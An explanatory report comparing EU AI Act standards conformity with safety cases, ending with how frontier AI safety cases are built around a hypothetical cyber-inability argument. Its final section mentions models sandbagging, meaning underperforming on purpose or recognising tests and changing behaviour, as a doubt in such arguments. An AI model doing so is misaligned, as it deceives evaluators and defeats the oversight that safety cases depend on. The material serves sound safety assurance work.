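# Standards conformity and safety cases as ways to show that advanced AI is safe enough

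## Two ways to show that an AI system is safe enough

A developer can use standards conformity or a safety case to show a regulator or customer that a product is safe enough to use. Standards conformity means showing that the product and the process used to develop it meet a published technical standard. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Both methods are older than modern AI. Makers of toys, machinery and pressure equipment in the European Union have long relied on standards, while operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms in the United Kingdom write safety cases.

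AI developers now encounter both approaches. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, relies on standards to give technical detail to its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software used to decide on welfare benefits, score borrowers or rank emergency patients. EU legislators have postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Safety cases have reached AI mainly through research and company policy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

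### Hazards, risks and rules

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are potential sources of harm, such as hospital software that can place a patient with a heart attack low in the queue. Safeguards reduce the danger. For example, a nurse may check the queue, or the software may flag every patient with chest pain. Some danger, called residual risk, usually remains, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. UK law sets a test for that decision by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation applies this test in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). An operator who departs from good practice has to justify why following it would be grossly disproportionate.

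A prescriptive standard specifies the processes, tests or documents that a developer must use. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives an old example, the instruction to drill rivet holes rather than punch them. Goal-based regulation instead sets the safety outcome and leaves the developer to justify how to reach it.

### Origins

Under the older European method, public authorities wrote technical specifications themselves, one type of product at a time, and differing national rules hindered trade. Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), legislators would write only the essential requirements, meaning the broad safety duties that a whole family of products must meet, and standards bodies would supply the technical detail. The standards would remain voluntary, but national authorities would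 have to presume that a product that followed them met the essential requirements. A manufacturer could still choose another design and prove its safety some other way. CEN, one of the standards bodies, explains the advantage in *The 'New Approach'*, which says that a legal requirement that defines a result and leaves the technical solution open stays valid as technology changes.

British safety cases began in the nuclear industry. Rushby dates them to the years after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. Operators today hold licences under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation enforces a licence condition that requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

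The early safety cases were narratives about a plant's design. In the late 1970s British engineers were considering an American reactor whose safety-critical shutdown system used computers. They found no good way to fit the computers into such a narrative, so they required an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals. A broader rationale for safety cases came from a government committee under Lord Robens, which argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should control it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry. According to Rushby, reformers hoped to replace box-ticking with real attention to hazards.

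### One product, two routes

Suppose a company sells software that ranks patients in an emergency department by urgency and leaves diagnosis to the clinicians. The AI Act Service Desk's *Essential Services*, a European Commission guidance page, lists such software as high-risk. In England, the company would need a safety case under DCB0129, a National Health Service (NHS) standard for manufacturers of health IT. A companion standard, DCB0160, covers the hospitals that use the software.

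The example doesn't cover software that also gives clinical guidance about individual patients, which may count as a medical device. If it counts as one in the EU, it must satisfy both device law and the AI Act, as Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains. Device law usually requires an outside assessor.

On the EU route, a committee writes the standard used to judge whether an AI system is safe enough. The European Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, and experts in a joint committee of two of them, CEN and CENELEC, draft the text. Commission officials observe but don't take part in the drafting. They later check the result against the law and, if satisfied, publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A European standard written at the Commission's request is called a harmonised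 standard. The Commission describes standard-setting as a private, market-driven activity that works by consensus, and says that it has no power to interfere with technical content so long as the text fits the law. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards and that the public cannot learn whom the experts work for. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

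A company that writes a safety case decides much of what it has to show. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 requires the company to run a risk management process, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Within these requirements, the company has to work out how its ranking could hurt patients, choose safeguards, and decide which tests would show that the safeguards work.

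The burden of proof starts with the company on both routes, but following a harmonised standard lightens it. A company that does so gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take the product to meet the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. In October 2026 the Commission cited EN 18286, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Following this standard gives the company a presumption only about how it organises its work, so it needs another cited standard or its own proof to show that the ranking is accurate. A safety case carries no such presumption, so if a reader doubts that nurses will notice a badly ranked patient in a crowded department, the company has to answer with evidence.

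Before sale, the product goes through a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements. For some products, this is done by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out outside assessments. Simple patient-ranking software does not need a notified body, under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*. Instead, the company checks its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation against the essential requirements, following the steps reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*.

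In England, manufacturers must also give their safety case report to the hospital that buys the product, as NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains. By contrast, a manufacturer that follows ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, may keep its files private and disclose only the residual risks. Suppliers that go through NHS England's own assurance process also submit a hazard log, which records the hazards they found and what they did about each. If the assessment succeeds, the NHS clinical safety group issues an authority to release the product, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*.

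A product that passes in the EU can be sold across the whole European market. The pass creates a legal presumption, which a national authority can overturn. A member state may withdraw a conforming product that it finds dangerous, and the Council of the European Communities foresaw in 1985 that the cause might be "a shortcoming in the standards themselves". Acceptance of a safety case is narrower, because it means only that a reader found the argument good enough for the stated use, with the stated residual risks. A hospital with different patients or fewer nurses has to consider the question again. Acceptance also doesn't move responsibility to the reviewer. When the NHS clinical safety group endorsed the safety work behind a technical guide for urgent-care decision software, it added that the endorsement transferred no risk to the group (NHS Digital, *An overview of the CDS API Implementation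 Guide Clinical Safety Case Report*), so responsibility stayed with the manufacturer and the hospital.

English practice is looser than this outline suggests. Health bodies currently need only "have regard to" the two DCB standards, although NHS England expects future versions to use stronger legal powers. Focus groups held by NHS England in 2025 found that the standards lack rules on AI governance.

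### The unstated argument in a standard

Any reasoned judgement that a system is safe has three parts: a claim about the system, the tests and records that the developer relies on as evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Rushby points out that standards generally specify only the evidence. The claims often come from legislation. Some argument presumably guided the committee's choice of evidence, but the published standard leaves that argument out.

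A standard might require makers of patient-ranking software to test it on 10,000 past cases and show that it misplaces fewer than one urgent patient in a hundred. This rule is based on the reasoning that past cases resemble future ones, errors on records predict errors on the ward, and staff will catch most of the remaining errors. The committee that writes the standard settles these points once, for every product. A company could pass the test with records that contain almost no children and then sell the software to a children's hospital. In a safety case, the company would have to state that its test records resemble the hospital's patients, and a paediatrician who read that claim could object.

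Developers of airliner software, for example, follow a guideline called DO-178C, which lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Rushby tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind its section on reviewing software requirements. The section's purpose seemed to be to show that the software requirements capture everything the wider system needs and add nothing else. Some objectives matched those two aims, but five did not, and Rushby could explain some of the five only as extra grounds for confidence. This matters in practice because developers may use an alternative method if they explain why it meets the safety objectives, but they have no official explanation of the existing methods to compare it with.

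A standard's safety argument can be good even if it is unstated. In 2015, Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements given to the programmers. Many experts also examine a standard, whereas a safety case written for one product may have no readers beyond its developer and a regulator. Rushby therefore favours combining the two approaches by having developers adapt argument templates that a whole professional community has examined.

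Combining standards with safety cases is already common. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, requires a safety case, as DCB0129 does for health software, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a nuclear safety case to show that the plant follows good engineering practice, including design codes and standards. A regulator of AI therefore has to decide how much of the safety argument a committee should settle for everyone, and how much each developer should have to write down and defend.

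### What kinds of evidence bear on the choice

Direct evidence about which method protects people better is scarce. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little serious research into whether safety cases improve safety, and the main study they cited relied on existing literature and interviews. They note that most other safety activities also lack such proof, so the useful question is whether a safety case regime does better than the alternatives, and under what conditions. An experiment to compare two methods would be expensive because the same safety work would have to be done twice, and few managers would agree to pay for that.

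Other evidence has to fill the gap, and each kind helps with a different part of the question. Legal texts set out what a company is entitled to do after a pass and what an authority can do afterwards, but they don't show how safe the approved products are. Theory can identify the hazards that each method is likely to miss, but not how often those hazards occur. Comparing the dates of requests, drafts and published standards with the dates of new AI models shows how far the rules lag behind the technology. Comparative studies come closest to a direct answer, but only for the tasks and people they cover.

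Accident investigations give the most detail about how a method fails. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes a safety case for a British military aircraft that missed obvious risks, including the one that led to a fire and 14 deaths in 2006. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, called the wider problem "paper safety", meaning documents that satisfy a procedure without reducing risk. However, investigators study failures, so their reports cannot show how often the same method prevented one. Compliance records show whether companies and hospitals produced the required documents, but not whether the documents made anyone safer. AI developers' published safety arguments let outsiders inspect the reasoning behind a release, though the developer chose what to publish and has a stake in the conclusion.

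## What conformity with standards proves under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's essential requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15. They bind the provider, meaning the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data and keep technical documentation. The system must also log its own operation, come with adequate information for users, allow human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. These duties contain almost no numbers. For example, Article 15 gives no figure for how many urgent patients a program may rank wrongly, so the provider must find one in a standard or work one out itself.

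### From legal duty to cited standard

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains what these standards should contain. They need firm requirements, because a document that offers only advice cannot support a presumption of conformity. They must also address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas existing international standards mostly help organisations protect their own objectives.

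A bank may treat a faulty lending model as a threat to its profits, while the AI Act is meant to protect applicants from being wrongly turned down. Partly because of this difference, the European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, as a way to meet the Act's quality management duty.

Experts in the joint committee, JTC 21, then write a draft and put it out for comment and a vote, which is called the enquiry. A final vote normally follows. CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote for six badly delayed drafts if the enquiry vote is positive, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

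The Commission reviews the finished text against a checklist. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people should be able to reproduce the tests. The requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

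A standard has no special legal status until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, however many companies follow it. Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards bodies could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026).

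### How far the presumption reaches

Article 40 creates the presumption of conformity. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act, showing which requirements the standard covers. The European Commission says the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts a product's conformity has to disprove it.

A provider may use a different standard or its own specification, but it must then explain in its documentation how that choice satisfies the law. Smith calls this a heavier burden of proof. In effect, the provider writes some of the argument that a safety case would contain.

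An authority can rebut the presumption for one product by showing that the product fails a legal requirement despite following the standard. If the standard itself is flawed, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Under Article 81 of the Act, when an authority acts against a product and the Commission agrees that a shortcoming in the standard caused the failure, the Commission must open the objection procedure.

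Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Suppose the patient-ranking software from the earlier example meets every requirement, but nurses come to trust it so much that they stop looking at patients near the bottom of the list. The national authority must then order the company to remove the risk within a set period. The company has to correct every copy it has supplied in the EU, and the Commission reviews whether the order was justified. Legislators accepted that a system can conform to the law without being safe. But the article only helps once somebody has noticed the danger and an authority has investigated it.

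If standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications, which carry the same presumption. The Commission must first have asked for a standard. It can then write specifications if the standards bodies refused the request, missed the deadline, did not follow the request's terms or dealt poorly with fundamental rights, and if no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Common specifications are more binding than standards, because a provider that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

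### Who checks the product

Under Article 43 of the Act, providers check their own systems in seven of the eight areas of use that Annex III lists as high-risk: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The text at the AI Act Service Desk prescribes this procedure, called internal control, for all seven, and providers can use it even if they ignore the standards. Biometrics is the eighth area, and systems in it only sometimes need an outside assessor. Summaries of the Act often state incorrectly that high-risk AI needs one, or that biometric systems always do.

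The rule differs for biometrics, the remaining area, where applying standards also makes self-assessment possible. A provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between checking itself and hiring a notified body. It must use a notified body if the standards don't exist, if it applied them only in part or not at all, or if the Commission cited them with a restriction, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.43* correctly summarises. Only the quality management standard had been cited by October 2026, so a company selling face recognition could not yet have assessed itself. If the buyer is a police force, an immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

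When a product containing AI already has its own EU safety law, as medical devices do, the AI goes through the assessment that law prescribes, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following all the relevant standards. If the product contains AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only by also following standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act, also lets the Commission limit AI requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection.

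The two procedures produce very different evidence. In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and later monitoring match that documentation. Nobody else has to review any of this before the system is sold. Under *Annex VII* of the Act, a notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, demand more tests or run its own, and, if other ways of checking are not enough, get access to the trained model. It also returns later to audit the provider.

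For most high-risk systems, therefore, a pass means that the company has judged its own product. The company also chose the criteria, unless it followed cited standards, which a committee wrote and the Commission reviewed.

A pass is also valid only until the provider substantially modifies the system, when Article 43 requires a new assessment. This rule is hard to apply to AI agents, which plan and carry out chains of actions with little human involvement, because their behaviour can change while they are running. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the essential requirements if nobody can trace the changes in its behaviour.

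### The standards in preparation

The main standards appear below with the articles they support. The descriptions are based on Nannini and colleagues, who worked from drafts dated January 2026, and on the JRC's account of what the Commission wanted. "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Article of the Act | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | 17 | The provider's procedures, responsibilities and records |
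| prEN 18228, risk management | 9 | Finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and testing the safeguards |
| prEN 18284, dataset quality and governance | 10 | How the provider selects and manages data, and whether the data are representative, correct and complete |
| prEN 18283, bias management | 10 | Detecting and reducing unwanted bias |
| prEN 18229-1, trustworthiness, part 1 | 12 to 14 | Logging, information for users and human oversight |
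| prEN 18229-2, trustworthiness, part 2 | 15 | Accuracy and robustness |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | 15 | Protection against attacks, including attacks specific to AI |

Supporting documents cover narrower technical matters, such as log formats and the evaluation of language and computer vision systems. The scope of the drafts is still changing. By July 2026 the committee had titled part 1 of the trustworthiness standard "Logging", according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). The title suggests that the committee now plans to cover user information and human oversight elsewhere.

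Most of these standards apply to every kind of high-risk system, from exam marking to border control, which limits how specific they can be. The JRC accepted that a general standard may be unable to set accuracy measures and thresholds for every system, or to list the right form of human oversight. It wanted the standards to explain how providers should choose a measure and a threshold, and what evidence they need to defend the choice. A provider that follows such a standard still has to argue that its own threshold is suitable. For accuracy and oversight, the European method may therefore end up requiring reasoning much like that in a safety case, although in most areas only the provider will examine that reasoning before sale.

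### What EN 18286 shows about a product

Only EN 18286 has completed the whole process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, in any sector. The standard adds detail to Article 17, which requires providers to have written procedures for designing, testing and validating their systems, managing data and risks, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Providers must also name the people responsible and keep records.

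If the company that makes the patient-ranking software meets EN 18286 in full, it has shown that it decides in advance when to test and who approves the results. A hospital that reports a dangerous ranking can expect someone to log the report, investigate it and, if necessary, inform the authorities. Conformity also makes the company's other evidence more believable, since a test result means little if nobody recorded which version of the software produced it.

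The company has shown nothing yet about how well the software ranks patients. Article 17 requires a test procedure but sets no pass mark. Two companies could both have exemplary procedures, even if one releases software that misplaces one urgent patient in a hundred and the other releases software that misplaces five. EN 18286 doesn't make the other standards compulsory either. Smith notes that the draft deliberately avoided doing so to let companies choose their own technical methods. EN 18286 directly settles only one of the three checks in a self-assessment, the one on the quality management system.

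It is also somewhat unclear how much legal protection the standard gives. The European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the quality management duty is in Article 17. CEN and CENELEC nevertheless present the standard as a clearer way to show conformity with Article 17, and the Commission has cited it.

### Openness in the drafting committee

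A committee settles much of the safety argument for everyone, so outsiders have good reason to ask who its members are. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 78 (55%) represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. In response, the European Commission cited a questionnaire by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. The two counts used different categories, and an independent expert in one could be a consultant in the other. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement, because the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's affiliations.

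The campaign group's complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their drafting in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to these standards. The Commission replied that drafts have no legal effect until they are cited, so the 2024 ruling doesn't extend to minutes, agendas or experts' contributions, and that releasing such papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the public may see such papers.

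Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that its review of finished standards was meaningful (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still encouraged the Commission to use its means to press those bodies for more openness, and made a series of suggestions. The finding supports the claim that someone outside the committee examines the standards, but it leaves open whether a citizen could reconstruct why the committee chose one requirement over another.

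### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include the large models behind chatbots. Article 53 requires providers to document these models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A model counts as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations or if the Commission designates it. Article 55 also requires providers of such models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

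Article 40 allows harmonised standards for these duties too, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Common specifications are not available either, because Article 41 allows them only after the Commission has requested a harmonised standard. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts drafted the code, which was published in July 2025. Article 56 provides for such codes and lets the Commission impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate. The code carries no presumption of conformity, so the Commission can ask a signatory for more evidence without first disproving anything. A provider that does not follow the code has to show that it complies by other adequate means.

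The code's Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments for models with systemic risk. A signatory first writes a framework for managing risk across its models. It then looks for systemic risks from each model, always including four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It studies each risk by testing the model, estimating likelihood and severity, and developing scenarios of how harm could occur. It compares the results with acceptance criteria it set itself, leaving a margin for error, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Other commitments cover safeguards, security and incident reports.

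Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. It argues that clarification is most needed on how companies divide the four responsibilities.

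### Is the model report a safety case?

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it normally has to send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The report describes the model and the results of the risk assessment. It must also justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The signatory explains how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders had input into the decision. It must update the report when it has reason to think the justification has been materially undermined.

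In content, the report closely resembles the safety cases used in British safety regulation. It contains a claim about a particular model, evidence for that claim, and reasons why the evidence supports it. If a company argues that its model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, it has to explain why its tests support that conclusion. It might add that the conclusion would fail if someone found a better way to draw out the model's knowledge, whereas many safety standards don't require developers to write down what would prove them wrong.

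The report required by the code has a looser form than a safety case, which breaks its main claim into smaller ones so that a reader can see which test supports which step and where support is missing. A signatory could satisfy the code with a long account of test results followed by a few pages of reasoning. The report is also narrower in scope, because it concerns systemic risks. A hospital that wanted to use the model to rank patients would learn little from the report about whether the ranking was safe in a crowded emergency department.

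The larger difference is who decides whether the risk is acceptable. A British nuclear operator's licence requires an adequate safety case, and the law sets a test for how far the operator must reduce risk. A signatory of the code chooses its own acceptance criteria, within the code's requirements, and can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. The model report is therefore close to a safety case as a document, but it doesn't need the regulator's acceptance, which gives a nuclear safety case much of its force.

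EU law therefore relies on standards for software that sorts job applications or ranks patients, but on developers' own written justifications for the most capable models, for which no standard exists.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, through remote access or the source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can require a provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious systemic risk, and it can restrict a model's availability or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

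These powers partly make up for the lack of an approval step, because the AI Office can test a justification after reading it. Signing the code gives no immunity, but the Commission must take a provider's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access for an evaluation, or for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

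## How a safety case for an advanced AI model is built

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models: the scope within which the case holds, the safety objectives, the arguments that the model meets them, and the evidence. The case must conclude with a claim about the outcome, namely that the risk is acceptable. A developer can cite compliance with a standard or the use of the best available tests only as support for that claim.

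### From scope to update

The developer first defines the scope of the safety case by specifying the version of the model, how the company trained it, its intended use and setting, its safeguards, and who can use it. In a safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use the model over the internet, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff. The form of access matters because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but can't recall one that people have downloaded. The developer also states how much change the case allows for. The sketch allows for the improvement expected over a year from better prompts and better software around the model, and requires a new case if the model improves more than that.

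The next step is to list the hazards. A general-purpose model could do harm in many ways, so developers have concentrated on catastrophes such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over the model. One influential framework counts only harms that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues question this threshold. They ask whether a subtly wrong goal that a model learned in training becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. A safety engineer would normally list the wrong goal as a hazard from the start, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be.

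The developer then sets the acceptable risk. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets no numerical limit for cyber risk, because nobody could reliably connect test scores to a probability of disaster. Its target is that the model pose no "unacceptable" cyber risk, which avoids false precision but leaves more to the reviewer's judgement. Many developers already have safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. A developer can take its target from its framework, but the safety case must then explain why a model that stays within the framework is safe enough.

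With the target set, the developer writes the top claim, such as "Deploying this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and breaks it into smaller claims until tests or records can settle each one. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, which must together cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be checked directly with a checkable one, such as a claim about a test score, and works only if the replacement is a good guide to the original. The supporting evidence can include test results, expert judgements, audits and emergency plans.

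The developer also records defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds. For example, a company might claim that its staff can take a dangerous model offline within a day, and cite a successful drill. A real emergency in which the shutdown took a week would rebut the claim. Missing timestamps in the drill's log would undermine the evidence. If the drill took place on a quiet night, an accurate log could still be a poor guide to a busy day with revenue at stake, which would undercut the inference from the drill to the claim. The developer can answer a defeater by changing the system or the argument. It records any unanswered defeaters as residual doubts, and someone has to decide whether to accept them.

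People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism. The team looks for flaws in its own argument, then experts elsewhere in the company do the same, and then outsiders do. The paper compares this to a court, where the prosecutor's bias offsets the defence lawyer's. In one case it cites, outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. Reviewers may also ask for a narrower claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), for example, suggests that the developer limit its claim to an environment with specific oversight. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a process in which both the critics and the final decision-maker can send the case back to its writer.

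After release, the developer keeps checking the safety case against what actually happens. If the argument relied on the model refusing 99% of harmful requests, the developer should track the actual rate. It should also revise the case after a major upgrade or when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, applied this to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The safety claim is valid for three months. If the company moves to a new version of the underlying model, the agent loses its permission to add code until the company has checked the case again.

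The company can follow this rule only if it knows the model has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers may update their models without notice. A business that builds on someone else's model could therefore be relying on a safety case for a system it no longer runs.

### Writing the argument down

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram. The Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation has three basic elements. Authors often add defeaters, as well as side-claims that state the assumptions behind an inference. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six elements: goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

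The table below writes out one small, invented argument and shows how each notation labels its parts.

| Statement | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot help a beginner find flaws in power-grid software | Claim | Goal |
| The claim concerns version 3 of the model, used through the company's website | Part of the claim | Context |
| The model's results in flaw-finding exercises are a way to judge this | Argument (substitution) | Strategy |
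| The exercises resemble the flaws in real grid software | Side-claim | Assumption |
| Solving the exercises takes the same skills as past attacks on grids | Support for the side-claim | Justification |
| The model scores below a junior security worker | Sub-claim | Sub-goal |
| Records of the test runs | Evidence | Solution |

An expert on power grids could challenge the side-claim, as the paediatrician could object to the test records in the hospital example. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read, but GSN gives context and assumptions their own boxes, which makes them harder to overlook.

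### An example: a model that cannot help with cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues apply these steps to a hypothetical model in their 2024 template. At the time, developers mostly argued that a model was safe because it lacked the capability to cause the harm, which is called an inability argument.

The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which don't, so it covers every possible attack. For conventional attacks, the developer claims that the model would not make attackers more capable even if it had no safeguards. Nobody can test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer instead commits to watching for novel attacks, revising the safety case and taking the model offline if necessary. This plan could fail if an attack does its damage before anyone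 notices, or if the developer is unwilling to withdraw a profitable product.

The developer next reduces "conventional attacks" to a list of scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main scenario, the attacker has some technical skill but little or no security knowledge. The attacker might be a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks, who looks for flaws in the systems of a power or water company and tries to exploit them. The model gives serious help, or "uplift", if it raises this person to the level of someone with one to three years of professional security experience.

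Developers should test at least the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that can't enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones. This inference fails if the list omits an important scenario, which could easily happen because governments keep some attack methods secret. It also depends on the same tasks being difficult for models and people. A model that failed at a beginner's task but succeeded at an expert's would pass the test and still be dangerous.

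The developer can't test the model on a real power grid, so it uses capture-the-flag exercises instead, in which the solver must find a hidden string of characters in a practice system. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The developer also needs a threshold score, ideally from an experiment in which people at each skill level attempt the same exercises with only internet search to help. Suppose the analysts solve 5 out of 40 and the junior security workers solve 20. If the model solves 8, that would support the claim that it can't raise analysts to the higher level. However, a company eager to release its model might choose exercises at which the model does badly. Scores on separate skills also might not show what the model can do when it combines them.

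Finally, the developer infers what the model can do from its test results. In one kind of test, people attempt the exercises with the model's help, although volunteers may be less determined than criminals. In another, the model attempts the exercises largely by itself, as an agent. Agent tests matter because an attacker who builds an agent may get more out of the model than one who only chats with it.

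This last inference fails if the testers missed some of what the model can do. Better prompts, tools such as a web browser, and further training on worked examples can all raise scores greatly. A hostile state might also train the model on a private collection of flaws that the testers have never seen. Under the template, testers should therefore keep refining their methods until the gains become small, and set thresholds low enough to leave a margin.

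The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models at the time could do this. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues noted that a model might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. They listed this as an unresolved, high-severity doubt about the inability argument they examined.

The conclusion depends on every step, so small doubts about each step add up. In a seven-part fragment of a cyber case based on this template, Barrett, Fox and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach about 95% overall.

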